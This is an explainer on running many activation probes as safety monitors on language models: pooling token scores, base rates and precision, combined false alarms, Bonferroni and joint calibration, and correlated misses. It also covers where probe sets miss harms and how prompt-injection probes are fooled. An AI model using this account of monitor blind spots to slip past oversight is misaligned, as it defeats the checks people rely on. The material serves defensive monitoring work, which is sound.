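# Running many activation probes at once: shared errors, combined false alarms and gaps in coverage

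## What activation probes are and how several run at once

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state while the model runs. It outputs a score for one trait, which is the harm or behaviour its developer trained it to detect, such as deception, hate speech or help with a weapon. Companies that serve language models to the public use probes to monitor traffic, often as a first filter before slower and more careful checks. A probe takes almost no compute to run, so a developer can attach dozens to the same model. The set has properties that testing a single probe can't reveal, such as the total false alarm rate and the harms that every probe misses.

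### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the activation. Most probes take it from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer adds its result to.

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation and one constant. Its score is

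z = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. In geometrical terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a given activation lies along it. Many systems squeeze the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold. Training consists of finding the w and b that best separate examples with the trait from examples without it.

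Some probes use a small neural network instead of the weighted sum. The gain can be modest. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a network with 1,382,147 parameters scored 88.2 at detecting harmful prompts, compared with 86.9 for a linear probe with 5,377 parameters.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for attaching probes to running models. In one example, Khatri trained linear probes for toxicity on GPT-2, a small early model, using 2,000 public comments, half of them toxic. With a threshold of 0.5, the layer-6 probe scored a friendly remark about a recipe at 0.025, and the model kept generating text. The probe scored an insult at 0.991, and the software stopped the model after one token.

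That probe read only the last token of the prompt. An exchange, meaning a user's request together with the model's reply, may run to thousands of tokens, and a probe can score each one. These scores must then be combined into one. The mean over all tokens is steady, but a short harmful passage in a long document barely changes it. The maximum catches the short passage but also picks up every stray spike. A moving average is a compromise between the two. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a version as a baseline in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, and the highest value reached is the score of the whole text. Suppose that ordinary tokens score 0 and the threshold is 3. One stray token with a score of 4 raises the average only to 2, which triggers no alarm. Three such tokens in a row raise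 it to 2, 3 and then 3.5, which triggers the alarm.

No pooling rule works best in every setting. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six rules on conversations in which a model's answer could do serious damage. The plain mean and two weighted averages did best, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation, and using the last token alone did badly. Kramár and colleagues found that, for cyberattack requests buried in long inputs, a weighted average raised too many false alarms and a design built on maxima did better. Probes for different traits may therefore need different pooling rules, and a score of 0.8 from one probe may not be equivalent to 0.8 from another.

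### Error rates and base rates

A probe's true-positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarise a probe's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

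AUC is useful for comparing probes but is a poor measure of how well one will work in deployment, where it runs at a single, usually strict, threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a monitor that combined activations with the visible text reached an AUC of 0.957 on high-stakes requests but caught only 64% of them at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. On a benchmark of AI agents under attack, another monitor had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the 5% threshold. McKenzie and colleagues similarly report that their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

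Then there is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. It determines precision, the share of alarms that are correct. With base rate π, true-positive rate T and false-positive rate F,

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The counts below come from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) and cover 100,000 exchanges, with a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
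|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

The detector and its AUC are the same in the top two rows, but precision falls from about a half to a twelfth. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured similarly low precision in a detector with an AUC of 0.879, which produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the traffic was hostile.

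Developers set the threshold using a calibration set, a collection of harmless exchanges, by choosing a value that only the tolerated share of them exceeds. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no higher than 5%. (The threshold is then the highest of the 59 scores. If more than 5% of harmless traffic scores above a given value, the chance that none of 59 cases does is less than 5%.) By the same formula, a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases. The calibration set also has to resemble live traffic. In Gao's agent tests, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false-positive rate produced rates of 19% to 20%.

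An agent's task may contain many points at which a probe can fire, so the false-positive rate per task can be much higher than the rate per point. Gao calculates that if the false-positive rate is 5% at each of ten independent points, 40% of harmless tasks raise at least one alarm.

### What the probe learns to tell apart

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, and the developer chooses both. The simplest choice is to use one kind of harm as the positives and ordinary text as the negatives. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes this way, for harms as different as employment scams, racial hate and weapons. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts of its own kind and ten everyday instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca. Because the negatives include no other harms, the weapons probe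 isn't trained to ignore racial hate. A direction that represents harmfulness in general would separate the weapons prompts from the everyday instructions just as well as one specific to weapons.

Alternatively, training can contrast each trait with all the others. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a monitor for small elements of behaviour, such as masquerading as a human or using payment tools, in which each training example carries exactly one label. Every example of one element is therefore a negative example for all the rest. This discourages cross-firing, where a probe for one trait responds to another. It may also mean that some harms are missed, since cross-firing can catch a harm that the probe was not meant to detect.

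Either way, the harmless examples can be too easy. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. On the usual test, a classifier given only text lengths and the position in the conversation reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. They then built two kinds of harder negatives: the same conversation at the same moment without the injection, and harmless notices formatted like the attack. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median 80% of the injection-free conversations and 98% of the notices. Adding such examples to the training data lowered these rates to 17% and 11%. Both kinds were needed because each fixed a different fault.

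In applications absent from the training data, however, Kale and Vishwanath's improved probes flagged only 58% of attacks written in plain text, while the standard probes flagged 95%. Strict thresholds also reduce the standard probes' false alarms on the harmless notices. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal traffic in the training applications, the standard probes still flagged 22% of these notices, compared with 2% for the improved probes.

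A probe can also appear to work in a new language only because the test is easy. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained harmfulness probes in English and tested them on nine other languages. In Amharic, the AUC was 0.977 when the harmless text was unrelated to the harmful prompts, but 0.561, close to guessing, when the harmless and harmful prompts resembled each other. In English, the AUC on the similar prompts was still 0.997.

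### One answer or several

A multi-label monitor has a separate output for each trait, so it can flag both traits in a message that threatens somebody and insults an ethnic group. A multi-class classifier has to pick one label, and because its outputs add up to one, a higher score for "threat" leaves less for "hate speech". GAVEL is a multi-label monitor, and 54% of the malicious dialogues it detected contained tokens with more than one active label.

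Separately trained probes running side by side also give several answers at once. Each learns its own weights from its own examples, whereas a multi-label monitor learns all its outputs together. The probes are independent in this sense, but their errors may not be statistically independent.

Either design produces a list of scores, and a rule turns them into a decision. An OR rule raises an alarm if any probe fires. Shah and colleagues applied it to their 55 probes by taking the highest score. An OR rule can also combine several probes for the same property. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) combines sixteen such probes at one layer, which together enclose a region that a single flat boundary could not. An AND rule raises an alarm only if every probe named in the rule fires, which suits harms that consist of a combination, such as posing as a human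 while asking for a payment.

### Why developers add probes freely

The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate how many operations a linear probe needs to read every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. They assume the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. Each activation requires one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. A hundred such probes would together use less than half a percent of the classifier's computation.

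Khatri timed GPT-2 on a laptop with eight probes running, each a small neural network. The probes added 1.28 milliseconds to the roughly 47 that GPT-2 needed per token, or 2.7%. Simpler probes added too little time to distinguish from measurement noise. The share would be larger on a graphics processor, where the model itself runs much faster, but Khatri did not measure it.

Training a probe also requires few positive examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) covers the case where a developer has collected only a few instances of a trait but plenty of harmless text.

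A new probe adds little computation itself, but its alarms can create a great deal of work for later checks. Many systems are cascades, in which a detector that needs little computation passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, if 1% of the material an agent reads contains attacks, a standard probe at its default threshold would send 315,000 of every million items to the second check. At one second each, that is about 88 hours of checking. Their improved probe would send 74,000, which would take about 21 hours.

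### Four ways in which probes interfere

Probes that only read from a model do not affect one another's scores. Each works on a copy of numbers that the model has already produced, so if a developer removed one probe, every other probe's score on the same text would stay exactly the same. A slow probe can still cause delays. Khatri notes that on a busy server, waiting for one probe may hold up every request in the batch.

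One reason probes make the same errors is that their weight vectors can be similar. If a new input shifts the activation by Δ, the score of a probe with weights w₁ changes by w₁ · Δ, and the score of a probe with weights w₂ changes by w₂ · Δ. When w₁ and w₂ point in nearly the same direction, the scores rise and fall together, even if the probes are labelled as detecting different things. A harmless text that sets off one probe is then likely to set off the other.

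Shared training data can unintentionally cause probes to make the same errors. Thirty probes trained on the same everyday instructions can all pick up the same shortcut, perhaps text length or an imperative tone, and then fail on the same unusual but innocent request. These correlated errors make the set of probes less diverse than its list of traits suggests.

The probes also share a false-alarm budget. If a developer will tolerate false alarms on one harmless exchange in a thousand, that limit applies to the whole set. Each new probe uses some of the budget, but it uses less when more of its false alarms fall on exchanges that other probes already flag. When the budget runs out, the developer must raise thresholds, and probes that worked well alone begin to miss harms.

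Finally, a system may respond to an alarm in a way that changes the later activations. If it stops the reply, the other probes have no further tokens to score. If it steers the model away from a behaviour, it subtracts a multiple α of some direction v from the activation. At that layer, this changes the score of any other probe with weights w by −α(w · v), which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Shah and colleagues cut the success rate of one automated attack from 94% to 50% by steering along the main direction that their 55 probes had in common. But this also lowers the score of any probe that reads along that direction afterwards, whether or not the harm has gone. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that the more traits developers steer at once, the more weakly they must steer each one to keep the text coherent.

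Companies that deploy models face the same choice of how to respond to a flagged request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes classifiers for several risky topics, including cybersecurity and biology, that send flagged requests to a different model. A probe trained on the first model's activations does not work on the second model's, so it cannot monitor the conversation after the switch. For requests about building frontier AI, Anthropic first announced that it would rewrite the prompt, steer the model or fine-tune it, without the user seeing the change. Any of these would have changed the activations that every other probe on the model reads. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company dropped the plan within 48 hours.

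## What probability theory says about many alarms

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a developer runs K probes under the OR rule, and each one flags a share α of harmless exchanges. A harmless exchange gets through only if all K probes stay silent. If their errors are statistically independent, the chance of that is (1 − α)^K, so the combined false-positive rate is

1 − (1 − α)^K

At α = 1%, ten probes together flag 9.6% of harmless exchanges and fifty flag 39.5%. For small sets, the combined rate is close to Kα because two probes rarely flag the same exchange by chance.

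Probes that read the same activations are unlikely to make independent errors. However their errors are related, the combined false alarm rate is at least the highest single rate, because the OR rule passes on every alarm from that probe. It is at most the sum of all the rates, which it reaches only if no two probes flag the same harmless exchange. Ten probes at 1% each can have a combined rate anywhere from 1% to 10%, and fifty can have one anywhere from 1% to 50%, and testing each probe alone can't narrow either range.

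*Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) models detectors whose false alarms partly overlap. The model assumes that each harmless case has its own false-alarm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that all the detectors fire independently at that rate for that case. Cases with a high rate therefore set off many detectors, while most cases set off none. The chance that none of N detectors fires is B(a, b + N) / B(a, b), where B is the beta function. The table applies this formula to probes with an average false-alarm rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.09 between the alarms of any two (a = 0.1, b = 9.9).

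| Probes | Lowest possible | Correlation 0.09 | Independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 16.8% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 21.7% | 63.4% | 100% |

Correlation between probes' errors slows the rise in combined false alarms but doesn't stop it. Chang and colleagues observed this in teams of image-reading models, one per camera, that looked for an object in a room and answered yes if any camera's model did. When the object was absent, teams of 4 were right 79.9% of the time and teams of 32 only 46.6%. If the errors had been independent, teams of 32 would have been right about 17% of the time. The amount of correlation may be different for probes, because they look for different traits in one text, while these models looked for one object in different pictures.

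### Shared false alarms and shared misses

For two probes, one number describes the dependence. Count each alarm as 1 and each silence as 0, let p₁ and p₂ be the two false-positive rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the alarms on harmless exchanges. The share of harmless exchanges that both probes flag is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

and the combined rate is p₁ + p₂ minus this share. With both rates at 1%, independent probes flag 1.99% between them. At ρ = 0.5 they both flag 0.505%, which brings the combined rate down to about 1.5%. Negative correlation makes almost no difference at such low rates, because the combined rate can't exceed 2%.

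The correlation between two probes' alarms is usually much weaker than the correlation between their scores, because an alarm requires an extreme score and moderately correlated scores are seldom extreme together. If two probes have normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5, and each fires on 1% of harmless exchanges, both fire on about 0.13% and at least one fires on 1.87%. The correlation between their alarms is only 0.12. When two probes' scores rise and fall together, most of their false alarms can still occur on different exchanges.

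The same formula applies to misses. If two probes cover the same harm, each misses a quarter of it, and their misses are independent, both fail on 6.25% of harmful exchanges. At ρ = 0.5, both fail on 15.6%. Correlation lowers the combined false-positive rate but also makes each probe a weaker backup for the other. This matters less when each probe covers a different harm and the developer isn't relying on one probe to catch harms assigned to another.

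*ReAP* (2026) reports results for two detectors that watch a robot for signs of failure, and the counts show both effects. On 75 successful runs, the detectors raised false alarms on 13 and 14 runs. If their errors were independent, about 24.6 runs would have had an alarm from at least one detector, but only 21 did. On 75 failed runs, the detectors missed 17 and 30 failures. Both would have missed about 6.8 of the same failures if their errors were independent, but they both missed 13. The overlap therefore prevented false alarms on fewer than four runs and left about six more failures undetected. A second robot controller showed the same pattern of misses, with 9 shared misses where 3.9 were expected. These samples are small and come from a single random seed.

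The alarm correlation was 0.32 on the OpenVLA controller's successful runs and 0.40 on its failed ones. The two figures need not be close. Ideally, the probes would raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges but miss different harmful ones, so a developer has to measure the overlap separately on harmless and harmful text.

### Splitting the budget equally

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes two standard ways to keep the combined false-alarm rate of parallel detectors within a budget α. The Bonferroni correction gives each of K detectors an equal share, α/K. These rates sum to α, so the combined rate cannot exceed α, whether or not the errors are independent. The Šidák correction gives each detector 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K), which makes the combined rate exactly α if the errors are independent. With a 1% budget and ten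 probes, Bonferroni allows each probe 0.1% and Šidák allows 0.1005%. So small a gain is little reason to rely on independence, and Leong points out that nobody has established a condition under which Šidák would be valid for the detectors in the paper's system.

Either correction causes probes to miss more harmful exchanges. Suppose that each probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless exchanges and 3 for harmful ones. The table shows what share of the harm it is meant to detect each probe catches as more probes share a total false-alarm rate of 1%.

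| Probes sharing the budget | False-positive rate of each | Threshold | Share of its harm each probe catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 3.54 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% |

To catch 75% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a probe would need harmless and harmful scores centred 3.76 standard deviations apart.

Splitting the budget among several probes can still be worthwhile. If ten harms are equally common and each probe catches only its own, a single probe catches 7.5% of all harmful exchanges, while ten probes on the same budget catch 46%. But if the harm that the single probe catches makes up 90% of the total, adding nine probes for the rarer harms lowers the share caught from 67.5% to 46%.

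### Calibrating the probes together

The Bonferroni correction sets thresholds stricter than necessary when false alarms overlap, because it counts an exchange flagged by five probes five times. Joint calibration avoids this. The developer runs every probe on the same harmless exchanges and standardises each score by subtracting that probe's average on harmless text and dividing by its standard deviation. The developer then takes the highest standardised score for each exchange and sets the threshold so that no more than the tolerated share of these scores exceeds it.

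How much this helps depends on how strongly the scores are correlated. For ten probes with normally distributed scores and a 1% combined false-alarm budget, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair lowers the threshold from 3.09 to about 3.03, so each probe catches 49% of the harm it targets instead of 46%. At a correlation of 0.9, the threshold falls to about 2.74 and each probe catches 60%. Bonferroni thresholds would use only about a third of the budget at that correlation.

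Chang and colleagues tested a form of joint calibration on their camera teams. With 32 cameras, a plain OR rule, in which each model answered yes whenever its probability of yes passed one half, had a balanced accuracy of 73.3%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on present objects and the accuracy on absent ones.) Fitting one threshold to the highest probability in the team raised this to 94.8%. The gap overstates what a developer would gain over Bonferroni, because the plain OR rule made no correction for team size. They also fitted a separate threshold for each team size, because the scores for absent objects rose as cameras were added. Likewise, a developer who adds a probe to a jointly calibrated set has to recalibrate the whole set.

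*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a single probe with two thresholds, one for what the user asks and one for what the model does. Harmless requests and harmless replies have different score distributions, so the team chose each threshold to give the same false-positive rate on short stretches of text. They then moved both thresholds by the same amount until at most 5% of harmless sessions triggered an alarm. The rate was 5.44% on new sessions from the same sources. They didn't compare this method with other ways of calibrating the two thresholds together.

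Standardising equalises the average and spread of the probes' scores but not their extremes. If one probe occasionally gives harmless text a score six standard deviations above average, that probe will produce most of the highest maxima and raise the threshold for every other probe. A developer can avoid this by replacing each score with the share of harmless calibration exchanges that score at least as high on that probe, and raising an alarm when the smallest of these shares is low enough. This takes more calibration data, since 500 exchanges can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

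A combined rate can also hide large differences between kinds of traffic. At the 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from their synthetic data, 6.9% of those from deployment and 19.3% of those from Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them. The last figure has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points.

### Giving some harms a larger share

Neither an equal split nor a single joint threshold takes account of how much each harm matters. Let fᵢ be the frequency of harm i, cᵢ the cost of missing one case, and Tᵢ(αᵢ) the share of cases that its probe catches at a false-positive rate of αᵢ. The expected cost of misses is the sum over all harms of

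fᵢcᵢ(1 − Tᵢ(αᵢ))

and the developer wants to make it as small as possible while the αᵢ add up to the budget. At the best allocation, fᵢcᵢTᵢ′(αᵢ) is the same for every probe, where Tᵢ′ is the extra catch per unit of extra false-positive rate. If it were higher for the weapons probe than for the spam probe, moving a little of the budget from spam to weapons would prevent more harm than it let through.

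Two probes with the normal scores described above share a total false-alarm budget of 1%. For one harm, frequency times severity is ten times as high as for the other. With an equal split, each probe gets 0.5% and catches 66% of its harm. The best split gives 0.91% to the probe for the more important harm and 0.09% to the other. The first then catches 74% of its harm and the second 45%, which lowers the expected damage from misses by about a seventh.

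The allocation also depends on how good each probe is. A probe that gains little from a larger share should get a small one, even if the harm it detects is serious, and that harm then needs a different kind of detector. The calculation assumes that a false alarm is equally bad whichever probe raises it. It also needs estimates of how severe and how frequent each harm is, which are likely to be rough for rare and catastrophic harms. The frequencies may also change in response to the monitor, because people who want to misuse a model have a reason to look for the harms with the strictest thresholds.

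### A million exchanges

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. There are ten kinds of harm, each with its own probe, and the probes have the same normal scores as before. An alarm counts as a catch only if it comes from the probe for that exchange's kind of harm. The table shows the calculation of precision for four settings.

| Setting | Combined false-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful exchanges caught | Precision |
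|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each probe at 1%, independent errors | 9.56% | 95,608 | 75 | 0.08% |
| Each probe at 0.1%, independent errors | 0.996% | 9,954 | 46 | 0.46% |
| Joint threshold, score correlation 0.9 | 1% | 9,999 | 60 | 0.60% |
| Each probe at 0.0005%, independent errors | 0.005% | 50 | 8 | 14% |

With every probe set to a 1% false-positive rate, reviewers would read about 1,276 alarms for each real case. Bonferroni thresholds reduce this to about 217, and joint calibration reduces it to about 168. Even very strict thresholds don't bring precision near 50%, and they miss 92 of the 100 harmful exchanges.

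For this reason, the alarms usually go to a second detector before anyone acts on them. If the second detector confirms 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the set with each probe at 0.1% is left with about 41 correct alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 29%. The 1% has to hold for harmless exchanges that have already set off a probe. These are likely to be harder to classify than average, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic would probably be too low.

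The low base rate is again the main reason so many alerts are false. In *StepShield* (2026), a test for monitors of AI agents, 8.1% of cases are harmful, and 60% of the alerts from a language model acting as judge were correct. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would mean that only 0.17% of alerts were correct.

### Testing every token

The calculations so far assume that each probe has one chance per exchange to raise a false alarm. A probe that scores every token and fires on any high score has one chance per token. If it flags 0.1% of harmless tokens and the errors are independent, it flags 63% of harmless replies that are 1,000 tokens long. Ten such probes perform 10,000 tests on each reply, so keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole reply within 1% under the Bonferroni correction would limit each probe to a rate of one in a million per token.

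Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so their scores are correlated and there are fewer independent tests than tokens. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that k sequential measurements count as about k/(2τ) independent ones, where τ is the distance over which the correlation lasts. With τ = 25 tokens, the 1,000-token reply amounts to 20 independent tests, and a single probe flags about 2% of such replies.

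The gap between 2% and 63% is too wide for a developer to derive the threshold from a per-token rate. A developer can set it reliably by calibrating on whole exchanges, using the final score that the deployed system would compute for each one. Alfano and colleagues calibrated on whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session. At the same thresholds, their probe flagged 0.80% of the short stretches of text in harmless sessions but 5.44% of the sessions themselves.

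When a monitor averages its token scores, short harmless texts cross a fixed threshold more often than long ones, because averages over fewer tokens vary more. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), which concerns detectors of AI-written text, shows this with simulated scores. A threshold that gave 1% false positives at 200 tokens gave 12.3% at 50 tokens and 29.5% at 10. Setting a separate threshold for each length restored the 1% rate, but the detector then caught only 14.8% of machine-written texts at 50 tokens and 4.3% at 10. If a set includes both probes that average token scores and probes that take the maximum, the first kind can raise excess false alarms on short exchanges and the second on long ones.

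### Thresholds from too little data

Strict thresholds require a lot of harmless data, and more probes require more of it. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. The score of a new harmless example from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1/(m + 1). *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) uses this argument for a detector of hidden signals in generated text. With 512 calibration examples, each of its two tests has an error probability of at most 1/513, so the probability of an error in either test is at most 2/513, or 0.39%.

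With two calibration examples, the same rule gives 1/3. A probe that raised no false alarms during calibration could then raise one on a third of new harmless cases. Twelve such probes, if independent, would together flag 99% of new harmless cases.

In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) ran almost exactly this check with synthetic data. Wang's monitors track statistics of a model's activations during further training and raise an alarm if the training seems to be damaging the model. Wang simulated twelve independent channels and set each channel's threshold so that neither of two calibration series caused a false alarm. On new series, the individual channels had false-positive rates of 4% to 58%, and at least one of the twelve raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

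The experiment on a real model had the same problem. Wang ran ten tests, checking five statistics for both rises and falls, and wanted a combined false alarm rate of 5%. Bonferroni allows each test 0.5%, but with two healthy training runs the measured rate for a test can only be 0, a half or 1. Wang repeated the evaluation three times, each time calibrating on two healthy runs and testing on the third. The monitor raised a false alarm all three times, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations out. Each run contained 60 measurements, but the healthy runs differed from one another by more than the measurements varied within a run. For probes on a language model, a thousand messages from two users could similarly contain much less information than a thousand messages from a thousand users.

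Joint calibration needs less data. A developer needs about 5,300 independent harmless exchanges to be 95% confident that all ten probes have false-alarm rates of at most 0.1%, but only 299 to be equally confident that a threshold on the maximum of the ten scores keeps the combined rate to at most 1%. With only 299, the threshold has to be the highest maximum among them, which on average about one in 300 new harmless exchanges will exceed. That is roughly a third of the allowed rate, so the probes miss harms that a lower threshold could have caught. With more data, the developer can let a few of the harmless exchanges exceed the threshold and bring the false-alarm rate closer to 1%.

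Small false-alarm rates are also hard to confirm after calibration. One of the language-model classifiers that Alfano and colleagues compared with their probe flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is still 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million sessions.

### Requiring more than one alarm

An AND rule raises an alarm only when every element is detected, so the error rates of independent elements multiply instead of adding. If a monitor wrongly detects each of two independent elements in 5% of harmless exchanges, it wrongly detects both in 0.25%. The rule-based monitor *GAVEL* relies on this when it flags a tax scam only if it detects both a threat and the topic of taxation.

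Under the AND rule, correlation raises the false-positive rate. By the two-probe formula, an alarm correlation of 0.5 raises it from 0.25% under independence to 2.6%. In *ReAP*, both detectors fired on 6 of the 75 successful runs, where independence predicts 2.4. The AND rule also misses every failure that either detector misses. It caught 41 of the 75 failures, compared with 62 under the OR rule.

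An intermediate rule raises an alarm when at least m of K probes fire. Its false-positive rate is much higher than the rate for m probes specified in advance, because there are many ways to choose m probes from K. Pollanen considers a surveillance system with 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 indicators specified in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But an innocent person matches five indicators on average, and the chance of matching any 15 or more is 0.0226%, or about 226 people in a city of a million.

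If ten independent probes each have a 1% false-positive rate, requiring at least two to fire gives a combined rate of 0.43%, compared with 9.6% under the OR rule. But this misses any harm that only one probe detects, however high that probe's score. Chang and colleagues had the same problem with objects visible to only one camera. With 32 cameras, majority voting reached a balanced accuracy of 80.4%, and requiring the best-fitting number of yes votes reached 91.9%. The jointly fitted threshold on the highest probability, which lets one confident camera decide, reached 94.8%.

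## Measurements of overlap between probes for different traits

### From angles to correlated scores

How far a set's false alarms overlap depends on the correlation between its probes' scores. For two linear probes reading the same activation, that correlation is

wᵢᵀΣwⱼ / √(wᵢᵀΣwᵢ · wⱼᵀΣwⱼ)

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two lists of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how much each number in the activation varies and how far each pair of numbers varies together. The numerator is the covariance of the two scores, and the terms under the root are their variances.

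Suppose an activation has three numbers that vary independently. One probe has the weights (1, 1, 0), so it adds the first and second numbers. Another has the weights (1, 0, 1), so it adds the first and third. If all three numbers have a variance of 1, the two probes' scores have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 each, so their correlation is 0.5. If the first number has a variance of 9 instead, the covariance is 9 and each score's variance is 10, so the correlation is 0.9. The angle between the probes' weight vectors is 60 degrees in both cases.

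Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between two probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine is guaranteed to equal the correlation between the probes' scores only if activations vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, even probes at right angles can have strongly correlated scores. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but the scores have a correlation of 0.8 if the two activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1.

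The correlation also depends on the text. On a test set that mixes harmful and harmless examples, two probes that detect the same harm have correlated scores simply because both work. Suppose their scores are uncorrelated within the harmful examples and within the harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and both probes score harmful examples 3 points higher on average. The overall correlation is then 0.69 if half the examples are harmful, but below 0.001 if one in 10,000 is. To predict shared false alarms, a developer needs the correlation on harmless traffic alone. The simplest way to get it is to run both probes on the same harmless texts and correlate their scores. This also works for nonlinear probes.

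### Fifty-five harms, one main direction

Shah and colleagues measured how closely their 55 harm probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct point the same way. For each layer, they put the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This method finds the direction that accounts for as much of the vectors' total squared length, or energy, as possible, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The effective rank K is the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share τ of the energy:

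K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

Here n is the number of probes and σ₁² is the energy along the first direction. Fifty-five orthogonal vectors of equal length would have an effective rank of 53 at τ = 95%. Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last.

If all 55 vectors were equally long and every pair had the same cosine c, the first direction would hold (1 + 54c)/55 of the energy. A share of 95% would require c = 0.949, or an angle of about 18 degrees between each pair. The real vectors may differ in length, and longer ones count for more in the total, so the true average cosine could be lower.

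The probes also overlap in the words they respond to. Shah and colleagues ran several probes on 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings, and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten words. Most of these words, such as "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", had nothing to do with either harm.

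The remaining differences between the weight vectors don't follow the subject matter, so a developer could not have predicted from the names of the harms which of these probes were most alike. Shah and colleagues clustered the vectors and compared the clusters with the broader harm categories in their dataset. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones, averaged 0.0003 across the layers and never exceeded 0.072.

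### How much the shared safe examples contribute

All 55 probes used everyday instructions from Alpaca as their safe class, and this alone makes weight vectors similar. To see why, treat each probe as the difference between two averages, the average activation on its harmful prompts minus the average on the safe prompts. Suppose the 55 harms have nothing in common. Each harmful average lies at a distance r from some centre, the safe average lies at a distance R from it, and all these displacements are at right angles to one another. Any two probes then have a cosine of

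R² / (R² + r²)

If the safe prompts are no further from the centre than the harmful ones, the cosine similarity between probes for unrelated harms is 0.5. These probes would be 60 degrees apart instead of 90, and one direction would account for 51% of the energy.

A cosine of 0.949 requires the safe average to be about 4.3 times as far from the centre as each harmful average. This could be because the model represents harmfulness strongly or because of a shortcut such as text length, and the effective rank is the same in both cases.

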